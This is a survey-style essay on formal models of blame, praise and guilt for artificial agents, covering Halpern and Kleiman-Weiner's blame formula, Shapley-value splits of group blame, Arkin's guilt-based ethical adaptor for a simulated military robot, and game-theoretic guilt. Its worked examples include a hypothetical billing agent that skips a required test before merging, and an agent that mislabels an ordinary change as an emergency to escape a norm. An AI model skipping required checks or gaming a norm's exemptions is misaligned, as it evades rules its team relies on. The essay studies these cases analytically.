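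Delta can't be the whole story, since Bob may be able to save Tom only by giving up his own life. If he does nothing, δ is 1, but few people would blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore discount blame by the extra cost of the alternative:

degree of blame relative to *a′* = δ × (N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, such as time, effort or danger. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the cost of an alternative excuses the agent for not choosing it. If the alternative would have cost no more than what the agent did, the blame is not reduced. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest value obtained for any alternative.

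Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define "blameworthy" so broadly that someone who diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, is fully blameworthy for the one death. They acknowledge that others might call the person who diverts it responsible but not to blame.

### Two honest answers

Suppose running the test would have cost the billing agent 20 units more than merging at once, and N is 100. The discount factor is then (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.8. In the three-variable model the test catches every relevant fault, so δ is the probability that the change contained one.

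| Probability of a fault | δ | Discount factor | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent believed before merging | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| What the team says it should have believed | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| What everyone knows after the double charges | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The agent can report 0.16 and the team 0.56 without either lying or miscalculating. They disagree only about how likely a fault should have seemed that afternoon, and agree about what happened, what the test would have cost and how much cost should count. Perhaps the agent was going by its record on other parts of the code, although according to the contributor guide, most changes to the billing code fail this test the first time.

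Either side could make the mistake in the last row. The fault looks obvious once the charges have happened, but the definition uses the beliefs that were available before the act.

The agent also had two alternatives besides running the test. By the team's estimates, asking a colleague to read the change might have lowered the risk by 0.3 at an extra cost of 5, which gives 0.285. Waiting for a full review on Monday might have lowered it by 0.7 at an extra cost of 70, which gives 0.21. The agent's degree of blame is the highest of the three values, so it remains 0.56.

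The choice of N also affects the degree of blame. If the agent believes that cost is hardly ever an excuse and sets N at 1,000, its figure rises to 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196. If the team is sympathetic to deadlines and sets N at 80, its figure drops to 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and running the test is still the alternative that gives the highest blame. The gap between the two figures narrows from 0.40 to 0.33, although the agent and the team disagree about the risk as much as before. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and call the size of the discount somewhat subjective, so two parties who compare only their final numbers may not notice what they disagree about.

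### Whose beliefs count

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think blame should always be calculated from the agent's own beliefs. A driver who has drunk several beers may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely. A doctor may honestly think a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read its warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use either person's own probabilities, and for the doctor they would substitute those he would have had if he had read the literature. Users of the formula can choose whichever probabilities they consider appropriate.

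This supports the team's 0.56 if the agent had the guide and didn't open it, but 0.16 looks fairer if nobody had given it the guide. The choice depends on whether the agent was to blame for its ignorance, the question that started the regress about unopened guides. One could apply the formula to the earlier decision to start work without reading the guide, but someone would then have to judge how likely trouble should have seemed at that point. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also concede that people would disagree about what a reasonable person ought to believe, and that real agents don't have a complete set of probabilities.

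Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, go further in judging AI systems by the beliefs they ought to have. In their setting, an AI makes decisions by itself when it is confident and passes the rest to a person. If the AI keeps a case and gets it wrong, they hold it responsible, together with whoever designed the rule for passing cases on, even when the person would have got it wrong too. They argue that the AI should always allow for the possibility that a person could help. That is a sensible standard for training a system, but in a case like this it blames the AI for an outcome that asking for help would not have changed.

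Teammates who want to use the agent's own beliefs can't observe them directly. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a driving agent whose faulty perception confuses 30 and 80 on speed limit signs, so it behaves just like an agent that speeds on purpose. The billing agent could help its team by recording its risk estimate before it merges, because the team would have good reason to distrust a figure of 0.2 that the agent first mentioned after the complaints came in.

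### Praise and the cost of a good act

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate praise by comparing a good act only with a default action *a₀*, the normal or expected thing to do. Reversing the sign on blame wouldn't work here either. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob has made Tom's survival much more likely than if he had shot Tom, but nobody praises people for not shooting their friends. An agent also earns no praise for an outcome it didn't intend. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome.

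Cost now counts in the agent's favour, because we especially admire people who risk their lives to do good. For an act that costs more than the default, the formula is presumably meant to be

degree of praise = δ + (1 − δ) × (c(*a*) − c(*a₀*)) / M

where M has the same role as N. The paper prints M − c(*a₀*) + c(*a*) in the numerator, but that pushes praise above 1 for every act costlier than the default, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner designed this term to prevent exactly that.

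Suppose the default is to run the required tests, and the billing agent writes an extra test that raises the probability of correct bills by 0.3. If this costs 40 units more than the default and M is 100, the agent's praise is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If it costs only 5 units more, the praise is 0.335. An agent that only runs the required tests rightly gets 0.

To avoid rewarding wasted effort, the full definition uses the cost of the least costly act that would have worked at least as well. An agent that chooses an act with a cost of 40 when one with a cost of 5 would have worked as well gets 0.335. But if no less costly act would have worked, effort can count for more than results. An act that makes the good outcome only 0.01 more likely at an extra cost of 90 gets 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.90, far more than the useful extra test.

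### A hundred fishermen

The formula for blame works poorly when many agents cause harm together. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more of them overfish this year, all the fish will die out. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he might as well do the same. They all overfish, and the fish die out.

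A fisherman's own catch matters only if exactly nine of the others overfish. Suppose he thinks that each of the other 99 has a 20% chance of overfishing, independently of the rest. Then his δ, the probability that exactly nine do so, is about 0.0017, and his blame can be no higher. The blame of all 100 fishermen adds up to at most 0.17, although together they destroyed the lake. Substituting the beliefs they ought to have had doesn't raise this total, because their beliefs were reasonable and their prediction came true.

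An agent that is certain the outcome will happen whatever it does has a degree of blame of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this even in a case like Frankfurt's, where a murderer intended to kill but was sure that someone would have made him do it anyway. They defend this by saying that nobody in real life can be quite so certain.

If each member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, none of them changes the probability that the victim dies, so nobody is responsible by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds this unacceptable. He adds a second test, under which an agent whose choice makes no difference to the probability of the outcome is still responsible if it could have made itself less likely to be a *cause* of the outcome. Each soldier who shoots is responsible by this test because he could have held fire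 and not killed the victim, even if that might not have saved the victim's life.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is δ plus a weight α times the increase in the probability of being a cause. Each fisherman's overfishing is almost certain to be among the causes of the collapse, so his degree of responsibility is about α. This avoids the near-zero result, but someone now has to choose α. The formula also measures responsibility, which Beckers considers necessary for blame but weaker than it.

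Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blame of the group as a whole. They take how much the fishermen would have lowered the probability of collapse by coordinating, and discount it by the cost of coordinating. The formula has the same form as before, except that the alternative is now a joint arrangement and its cost includes setting it up. Suppose a system of fines would have lowered the probability of collapse by 0.9.

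- If fines cost the group 20 units more than carrying on as before, and N is 100, the group's blame is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- If no two fishermen speak the same language and the extra cost is 95, it is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

The group's degree of blame depends on whether the fishermen could have coordinated, regardless of whether they wanted to. Modelling each step, such as lobbying politicians or installing sensors on boats, would be extremely difficult, so Friedenberg and Halpern skip these details and assign a cost directly to each set of probabilities that the group could have brought about. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it hides the hardest estimate in a single number. Two fishermen who disagree about whether a meeting would have worked will also disagree about how much blame the group bears.

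### Dividing the group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern want the division of a group's blame among its members to satisfy three conditions. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the members must not change anyone's share. And if a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large as in the second. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation.

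One can calculate each member's degree of blame by supposing that the members join the group one at a time. Each adds something to what the group could have done to prevent the harm, and so to the group's blame. A member's degree of blame is the average amount it adds to the group's blame over every possible order of joining.

Suppose three agents worked on the billing change, and the team put the probability of a fault at 0.7. The billing agent could have run the test at a cost of 20, so its degree of blame is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A reviewing agent could have read the code line by line at the same cost but would have caught only half the faults, so its degree of blame is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. A scheduling agent could have prevented nothing alone, but it could have cut the cost of the billing agent's test to 10 by assigning a faster machine. The joint blame of the billing and scheduling agents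 is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The reviewer would have caught no further faults once the test had run, so the blame of all three together is also 0.63.

| Order of joining | Billing agent adds | Reviewer adds | Scheduler adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, reviewer, scheduler | 0.56 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Billing, scheduler, reviewer | 0.56 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Reviewer, billing, scheduler | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
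| Reviewer, scheduler, billing | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Scheduler, billing, reviewer | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduler, reviewer, billing | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.455** | **0.14** | **0.035** |

The shares add up to 0.63. With the billing agent's own estimate of 0.2 for a fault, the shares would be 0.13, 0.04 and 0.01, so dividing the blame does not resolve the disagreement about beliefs. The division does lower the billing agent's blame from 0.56, when it was judged alone, to 0.455, because a colleague could also have caught the fault.

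Friedenberg and Halpern's example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone wants the bill to pass, but five members vote against it for their own reasons and it fails. Any *n* members could have put pressure on the committee at a cost of 100 each, raising every member's probability of voting yes by 5*n* percentage points. Friedenberg and Halpern calculate blame from the point of view of each of six members.

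| Whose beliefs | Group's blame | Own blame |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1: voted no, thought each of the others 60% likely to vote yes, would have paid 2,000 to switch | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Member 2: as member 1, but switching would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Member 3: as member 1, but thought pressure added only 3 points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Member 4: as member 1, but thought pressure cost 150 per person | 0.361 | 0.068 |
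| Member 5: as member 1, but thought the others only 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Member 6: as member 1, but voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The group's figures are consistent with N = 5,000. Member 1 believes that pressure from all seven would have raised each other member's chance of voting for the bill from 60% to 95%, and the bill's chance of passing by 0.453, at a cost of 700. The group's degree of blame is then 0.453 × 4,300 / 5,000 = 0.390. Member 3 believes pressure is less effective. By its beliefs, the group is less blameworthy but member 3 is more so, because its own vote mattered more when the group had few other options. A member therefore can't always reduce its own blame by believing that the group was powerless.

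If the fishermen are all alike, each gets a hundredth of the group's blame of 0.72, or 0.0072. That is about four times the earlier figure but still tiny, and an agent that ignored any blame below 0.1 would feel no more guilty than before. The shares are so small because they must add up to the group's total. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper's comparison of collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. They also note that courts sometimes let an injured party recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, though they think this reflects considerations other than blame.

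A group also cannot always avoid the problem by organising its decisions differently. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when parties decide one after another and each makes a meaningful contribution, more than one of them will be responsible in some cases.

Another objection to the Shapley value is that an agent can improve the group's result and receive more blame for it, as *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows. In an invented example, an agent waits for a partner who never turns up, and the pair achieve 0. With the partner's help they would have achieved 10, and if the agent had worked alone it would have achieved 1 whatever the partner did. The Shapley value gives the agent a blame of 0.5 for waiting and 4.5 for working alone, because working alone also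 rules out the result of 10, so an agent that wanted to minimise its blame would keep waiting.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a way to divide blame that avoids this flaw but leaves some of the group's blame unassigned. They also want a rule that an agent shouldn't get more blame just because its judges don't fully know how it behaves. The team's verdict on the billing agent could easily break that rule.

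Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the Shapley division to actions that may fail. Two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have stopped the first with a probability of 0.8 and the second with a probability of 0.4. Even if both had braked, they would have crashed with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so they share responsibility for only the remaining 0.88. The first vehicle gets 0.64 of it and the second 0.24, because the first could have done more to prevent the crash. The model doesn't cover whether a vehicle that usually can't stop should have been driving in the snow. Mu and Najib also show how to find stable combinations of strategies when agents weigh their expected responsibility against rewards such as a shorter journey.

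All these divisions take a lot of computation for large groups. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) notes that the Shapley value for *k* agents requires 2^*k* counterfactual scenarios. For 100 fishermen who differ from one another, that is more than 10^30.

### Where the norm disappears

In the three-agent example, the reviewer received 0.14 and the scheduler 0.035, although neither broke a rule. Conversely, if the billing agent breaks the team's norm by skipping a required test that it knows can't find anything in this change, δ is 0 and so is its blame. Breaking a norm affects the score only as far as it makes a bad outcome more likely. Courts may also consider how far someone departed from a legal norm, which Friedenberg and Halpern note but leave to future work. Beckers sets aside responsibilities that come from social expectations,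 such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship.

The formula allows the outcome to be any event the model can describe, so one could treat the breach itself as the outcome. Skipping the test then raises the probability of a breach from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 and the billing agent's blame is 0.8, however unlikely a fault was. But every deliberate breach with the same extra cost would also get 0.8, whether the rule concerns customers' money or the spacing of comments. The formula would also need a weight for the importance of the norm, like the salience that Ferreira and colleagues gave their smoking ban. And an agent that had never heard of the rule would calculate its blame as 0 from its own beliefs, which raises the dispute about whose beliefs count again.

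Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, start with a rule about which combinations of actions are acceptable. An agent is responsible for a violation if it could have guaranteed compliance whatever the others did. When all 100 fishermen overfish, none of them could have guaranteed compliance alone, so the violation falls into what Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) deals with agents that avoid a norm by making it stop applying. For example, if emergencies are exempt from the test, the billing agent might label an ordinary change as an emergency. Under one of the paper's definitions, an agent is responsible if another available action would have made the norm less likely to stop applying. The learning process counts non-compliance against the agent only if it was responsible in this sense, so non-compliance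 in a real emergency that the agent did nothing to bring about would not count against it.

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) answer separately the questions that a single number would combine. Their system audits signed records of messages between agents and reports which duties applied, whether an agent breached one, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. It grades causal involvement using Hana Chockler and Halpern's older measure: 1 / (1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of other changes needed before this agent's choice would have been decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter gets 1/6. The grades need not add up to a fixed total.

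For Du and Chen, an agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and the breach made a difference. The reviewer and the scheduler would not be culpable unless the team had given them a duty to check or to help. An agent that skipped a useless test would have a breach on its record but would not be responsible for any harm. The system can apply only duties registered in advance, so an understanding that the whole team shares but nobody has written down would not count.

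## Guilt as a penalty an agent imposes on itself

The billing agent could calculate how much it is to blame and still skip the same test again the next day. A designer has to attach a penalty to that judgment for it to affect the agent's behavior. Several researchers have built such penalties into artificial agents and called them guilt. As with shame in the simulated characters, the word refers to a variable or disposition in the program.

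### A robot that gives up its bombs

In *An ethical adaptor* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, described a prototype of a simulated military robot that loses weapons as its guilt rises. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, explains in detail how it works. The US Army Research Office paid for the research.

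The robot has a component called the ethical governor, which checks each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In one simulation it stops a drone from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral, because it classes the cemetery as a protected cultural site. The governor also estimates how much unintended damage an attack will do. A second component, the ethical adaptor, takes over once the robot has fired. It compares the damage that followed with the governor's estimate, and adds guilt if, for any type of damage,

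actual damage − estimated damage > *t*

where *t* is a margin of tolerance. If the designers set *t* to 0 for civilian casualties, a single unexpected casualty is enough.

To decide how much guilt to add, Arkin and colleagues adapted a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck. The original gives the probability *P* that a person feels guilty in a given situation:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*(β − θ)

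Here β is the power of the situation to induce guilt, θ is the person's threshold for guilt, and *a* is a weight for the situation. If β equals θ, the person is as likely as not to feel guilty. The power of the situation is a weighted sum of components plus a constant:

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + … + τ

The adaptor uses *a*(β − θ) directly as an amount of guilt. Its components also differ from those of the original model. Smits and De Boeck describe guilt through such things as judging that one has broken a norm, worrying about the act and wanting to make amends, whereas the adaptor only measures damage:

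| Component | Weight (σ) |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allows | 25 |

The factor *a* depends on the mission's military necessity. It is 1 if the necessity is low, 0.75 if it is medium and 0.5 if it is high. Arkin and colleagues chose all these values arbitrarily, to demonstrate the mechanism.

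In their main example, an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols between two zones where it may attack. Each type of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. In the first zone the robot drops a guided bomb, having estimated that no civilians would be hurt and that no building would suffer excessive damage. Ground forces then discover that two civilians have died, and the robot itself observes a badly damaged building. Arkin and colleagues count each of these as an underestimate of one step. The mission has medium necessity, and τ and θ play no part in the printed sum, so

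guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeds the threshold for guided bombs, and the adaptor switches them off. In the second zone the robot has to use a Hellfire missile. Again more civilians die than it expected, and its guilt reaches the maximum of 100. The adaptor now switches off every weapon, although the robot can still do reconnaissance. Its guilt can't fall during the mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

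### What the robot is guilty of

Only 1.5 of the 57.75 points come from the two deaths themselves. The underestimate of casualties adds 37.5, and the damage to the building adds 18.75. If the robot had correctly predicted both the deaths and the damage, the adaptor would have added no guilt.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives almost the opposite result. It assigns no blame for a death the agent was certain wouldn't happen, and possibly full blame for one it expected. Arkin and colleagues want guilt to arise only from unintended effects, and they rely on the governor to prevent unlawful harm that the robot foresees. The adaptor's variable therefore mainly measures how wrong the robot's forecasts have been, which is a sensible reason to take away its largest bombs but a poor measure of how much blame it deserves.

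Military necessity also affects guilt twice, first by determining how many casualties are excessive and then by scaling the guilt for them. The bombing that produced 57.75 points would have produced 77 on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity.

Arkin and colleagues reserve the word "shame" for condemnation of the whole agent. But their guilt variable accumulates over a mission until it bars the robot from any further attack. This is in effect a judgement on the robot's general fitness to use force, which by their own distinction is closer to shame than to guilt.

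IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* raises another objection, that programmed guilt begins only after the weapon has done something terrible. Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot that can lay down its arms after unexpected harm is better than one that can't. This is partly reasonable, since the limits apply to the robot's later attacks. But people often value guilt because it leads someone to do better, and the prototype only restricts itself. Its designers planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions to the governor, but they had not implemented it.

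### When critics can raise the robot's guilt

The robot judges itself, but operators and other friendly personnel can also raise its guilt by criticising it, and the constant τ in the formula comes from their input. In the example, ground forces reported the two deaths. People also set the weights, the thresholds and the importance of the mission. They may be able to restore the robot's weapons if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

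The robot still assesses itself in a limited sense. It starts an assessment after every attack, without waiting for a complaint, and compares the result with its own earlier estimate. It then imposes a penalty on itself that it cannot undo.

But criticism and self-assessment add to the same variable, so the robot cannot conclude that a critic is wrong. If an officer blames it for a building that another aircraft hit, its guilt still rises. Adam and colleagues' logic allowed an agent to disagree with its critics. To allow this, the adaptor would need a separate variable for other people's criticism. An after-action review could then examine the cases in which criticism and self-assessment differed.

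It is less clear whether people want military robots to have guilt. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports a survey completed in 2007 in which 49% of participants thought guilt would be beneficial in such a robot. More of them, 59%, thought sympathy would be, and 75% opposed anger. The typical participant was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figures may not reflect wider opinion. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to add emotions such as compassion and remorse to robots that care for children or the elderly.

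### Guilt as part of the payoff

Guilt can also influence a decision in advance, as it did for the simulated drivers, if the agent subtracts the guilt it expects from the value of each option. Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, does this with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. His normative game gives every outcome an ideality, which measures how well it satisfies a norm. It also gives every agent a sensitivity κ, which measures how far the agent has made the norm its own. Guilt is then

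guilt = κ × (the best ideality the agent could have secured, given what the others did − the actual ideality)

The difference in brackets is the agent's degree of responsibility for the violation. An agent with a sensitivity of 0 never feels guilty, and for every other agent, guilt reduces the value of an outcome.

For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without guilt, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

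Lorini sets the ideality of an outcome to the lowest payoff anyone receives. This follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are fair only if they benefit the worst off. The results for one of the two agents are:

| The agent | The other | Agent's payoff | Ideality | Guilt | Payoff minus guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 | 3κ | 5 − 3κ |
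| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | κ | −κ |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent could have raised the lowest payoff from 0 to 3 by cooperating, so its guilt is 3κ. Cooperating with a cooperator is a best reply when 3 ≥ 5 − 3κ, or κ ≥ 2/3.

Against a defector it is still best to defect, however sensitive the agent is. An agent that doesn't know what the other will do must therefore consider the probability *p* that it will cooperate. Comparing the expected value of the two options shows that a sufficiently sensitive agent cooperates if

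*p* ≥ (1 + κ) / (4κ − 1)

With a sensitivity of 2/3, the agent has to be certain that the other will cooperate. The required probability falls to 2/3 with a sensitivity of 1 and to 3/7 with a sensitivity of 2. It stays above 1/4 even for an extremely sensitive agent.

### Guilty of being exploited

The third row of the table is odd because the agent feels guilty even though it cooperated in good faith and got nothing while the other took 5. It feels guilty because defecting would have raised the lowest payoff, which was its own, from 0 to 1. The norm doesn't distinguish between harming someone else and letting someone else harm you. Few people would say that the exploited agent owed anyone an apology, though one might call its choice a breach of a duty to oneself.

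The problem comes from this norm, and the formula for guilt can be used with others. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, also tried defining ideality as the sum of the payoffs, following the economist John Harsanyi. The next table compares guilt under Rawls's norm, Harsanyi's norm, and a third possible norm that gives mutual cooperation an ideality of 3 and every other outcome 0. Each entry is a multiple of κ.

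| The agent and the other | Lowest payoff | Sum of payoffs | Only mutual cooperation counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent exploits a cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A defector exploits the agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 3 | 0 |

When guilt is based on the sum of payoffs, the exploited agent no longer feels guilty, but an agent that defends itself against a defector does. Mutual defection gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2, and the agent could have raised it to 5 by letting the defector exploit it. An agent feels more guilt for defecting against a defector than for exploiting a cooperator, so one with a sensitivity between 1/3 and 2 cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators.

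If only mutual cooperation counts, the agent feels guilty exactly when most people would expect it to. It still needs a sensitivity of 2/3 before it will cooperate with a cooperator, and it still defects against defectors because defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. With a sensitivity of 1, the agent now cooperates if the other is at least 1/2 likely to cooperate. Lorini's norm requires a probability of 2/3 because under it, being exploited brings guilt as well as a loss.

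Gaudou and colleagues compared the first two norms in a simulation with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They created one agent for each level of sensitivity from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1, and paired them at random for 5,000 rounds. Each agent remembered how often each of the others had cooperated with it and used that record to choose its best reply.

When the norm was the sum of payoffs, agents with a sensitivity below 1 always defected and those above 1 always cooperated. There is a single threshold because the payoffs are evenly spaced; with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 there are two, as above. Less sensitive agents exploited more sensitive ones and earned more on average. When the norm was the lowest payoff, agents responded to what their partners had done before, and the more sensitive agents earned more. These earnings count only material payoffs and leave out guilt.

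Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) further studied the norm based on the lowest payoff. They found that high sensitivity is beneficial in the long term if agents have enough time to settle into mutual cooperation. Sensitivity and cooperation can also spread together through a population that starts with only defectors.

### When the agent knew

Lorini's formula calculates guilt from what the others actually did, even if the agent had no way of knowing it. Suppose an agent reasonably expects the other to defect, and defects too. If the other cooperates instead, the agent's guilt is the same as if it had exploited a cooperator on purpose.

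In 2014 Lorini, Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor published a logic that can mark the difference, in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*. They build on a logic of "seeing to it that", in which an agent brings something about if its choice guarantees it whatever the others choose. To this they add three kinds of knowledge:

- what an agent knows before it chooses
- what it knows after it has chosen but before it learns the others' choices
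- what it knows once all the choices are public

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has just defected knows that the other agent will get either 0 or 1. If the other cooperated, the defector learns only when the choices become public that the other got 0 and could have had 3. The defector may be guilty as soon as it has chosen, or only once it learns what the other did, depending on which kind of knowledge a definition of guilt refers to.

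In Lorini, Longin and Mayor's logic, guilt and pride are responses to one's own responsibility, while moral disapproval and approval are responses to the responsibility of others. They extend the analysis to groups by defining collective responsibility and collective guilt. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) later adds belief, duty and intention, so it can also take account of what an agent wrongly believed or was trying to do.

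### Why guilt might survive

An agent that penalises itself is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) asked under what conditions guilt would still spread. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma ten times in a row. An agent that cooperates loses *c* points, and its partner gains *b*. A guilty agent loses γ points each time it has to relieve its guilt, which represents self-punishment.

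There are six types of agent. Unemotional cooperators always cooperate, and unemotional defectors always defect without feeling guilty. The other four types defect in the first round, but differ in whether guilt makes them cooperate from then on and whether their guilt depends on the partner.

Agents with non-social guilt feel guilty about their own defection regardless of what the partner does or feels. Agents with social guilt don't feel guilty towards a partner that has done wrong and feels no guilt about it. Social guilt reduces an agent's payoff by an additional γₛ, for the effort of observing what others feel and showing its own guilt. The rule for social guilt becomes circular if two such agents both defect in the first round, because each should feel guilty only if the other does. It would be consistent for both or neither to feel guilty, and the model assumes that both do.

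Suppose that *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and γ = 1, and that social guilt has no extra cost. The scores over ten rounds are then:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social guilt, reforms – unemotional defector | −10 | 18 |
| Social guilt, reforms – unemotional defector | 0 | 0 |
| Social guilt, reforms – the same type | 8 | 8 |
| Social guilt, reforms – non-social guilt, keeps defecting | −10 | 8 |

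In the first pairing, the guilty agent loses 1 point to guilt and then cooperates nine times with a partner that never does. Social guilt avoids this, but the last pairing shows that it is vulnerable to a partner that feels guilty in every round and doesn't change. That partner loses 10 points to guilt but gains nine rounds of cooperation, so it scores as well as an agent that reforms when paired with another that reforms. If guilt took 2 points each time, this partner would score −2, while two agents that reform would score 7 each. Guilt therefore has to take more points than cooperation does, or an agent can do just as well by feeling guilty without changing.

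It mustn't cost too much either. Cimpeanu and colleagues derive a condition under which agents that reform out of social guilt are more likely to take over a large population of unemotional defectors than the other way round. For ten rounds, it is

γ + 11γₛ < 9(*b* − *c*)

If *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and γ = 1, the extra cost of social guilt has to stay below about 0.73.

### Who meets whom

These results are for pairs of types. To study all six together, Cimpeanu and colleagues let agents copy more successful ones in three kinds of population. In the first, each of 100 agents meets all the others. In the second, 900 agents occupy a square grid and meet only their four neighbours. The third is a scale-free network of 1,000 agents, in which a few agents have very many connections and most have few. The simulations on the grid and the network ran for a million steps.

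| Population | Social guilt with reform | Non-social guilt with reform |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | Spreads if its extra cost is small, and is most common when γ is close to *c* | Does not spread |
| Square grid | With *b* = 2 and an extra cost of 0 or 0.1, dominates for γ from about 1 to 8 | Can survive at intermediate values of γ if social guilt has an extra cost |
| Scale-free network | With *b* = 2, much as on the grid; can thrive even at very high γ if its extra cost is low | With *b* = 4, common across the whole range of costs tested |

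When everyone interacts with everyone, the population tends to cycle between strategies. Social guilt replaces unemotional defection. Non-social guilt then replaces social guilt, because it achieves the same cooperation without the extra cost. That leaves the population open to unemotional defectors again.

On the grid and the network, cooperating agents form clusters. Those inside a cluster mostly meet one another, so defectors have fewer chances to exploit them. On the grid with *b* = 4, unemotional cooperators often win, and social guilt dominates only when γ is high. The scale-free network with *b* = 4 produces more cooperation than the grid, which Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute to the success of non-social guilt.

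Non-social guilt is more convincing as self-assessment, because a partner's lack of remorse doesn't change whether one's own first defection was wrong. Social guilt is a better defence against exploitation, but its success in a mixed population is evidence of which agents others will copy, and little evidence of which agents judge themselves correctly. The model also contains no accidental defections, so it can't test whether guilty agents would penalise themselves for them.

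It also assumes that an agent can tell whether its partner feels guilty. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) studied a related game in which players make errors and can apologise, and some apologise but go on defecting. In their models, guilty apology is more likely to evolve if the players interact for a long time, apologising doesn't lower the apologiser's payoff too much, and guilt is hard to fake. A program can print an apology and lose almost nothing by it. The simulated helicopter's guilt would be harder to fake, because its operators could check whether the bombs were still available.

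### Agents that live for praise

The guilty agents described so far all have a standard of their own, even if others can influence the result. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) includes some agents that learn entirely from the praise and blame they receive. In its simulated world, BridgeWorld, 100 agents cross bridges each day from a central island to one of four others to look for food. Each has a one in ten chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent rescues it. If the rescue fails, both drown. Agents can also ask one another where the food is or beg for some, and the agent they ask may lie or refuse.

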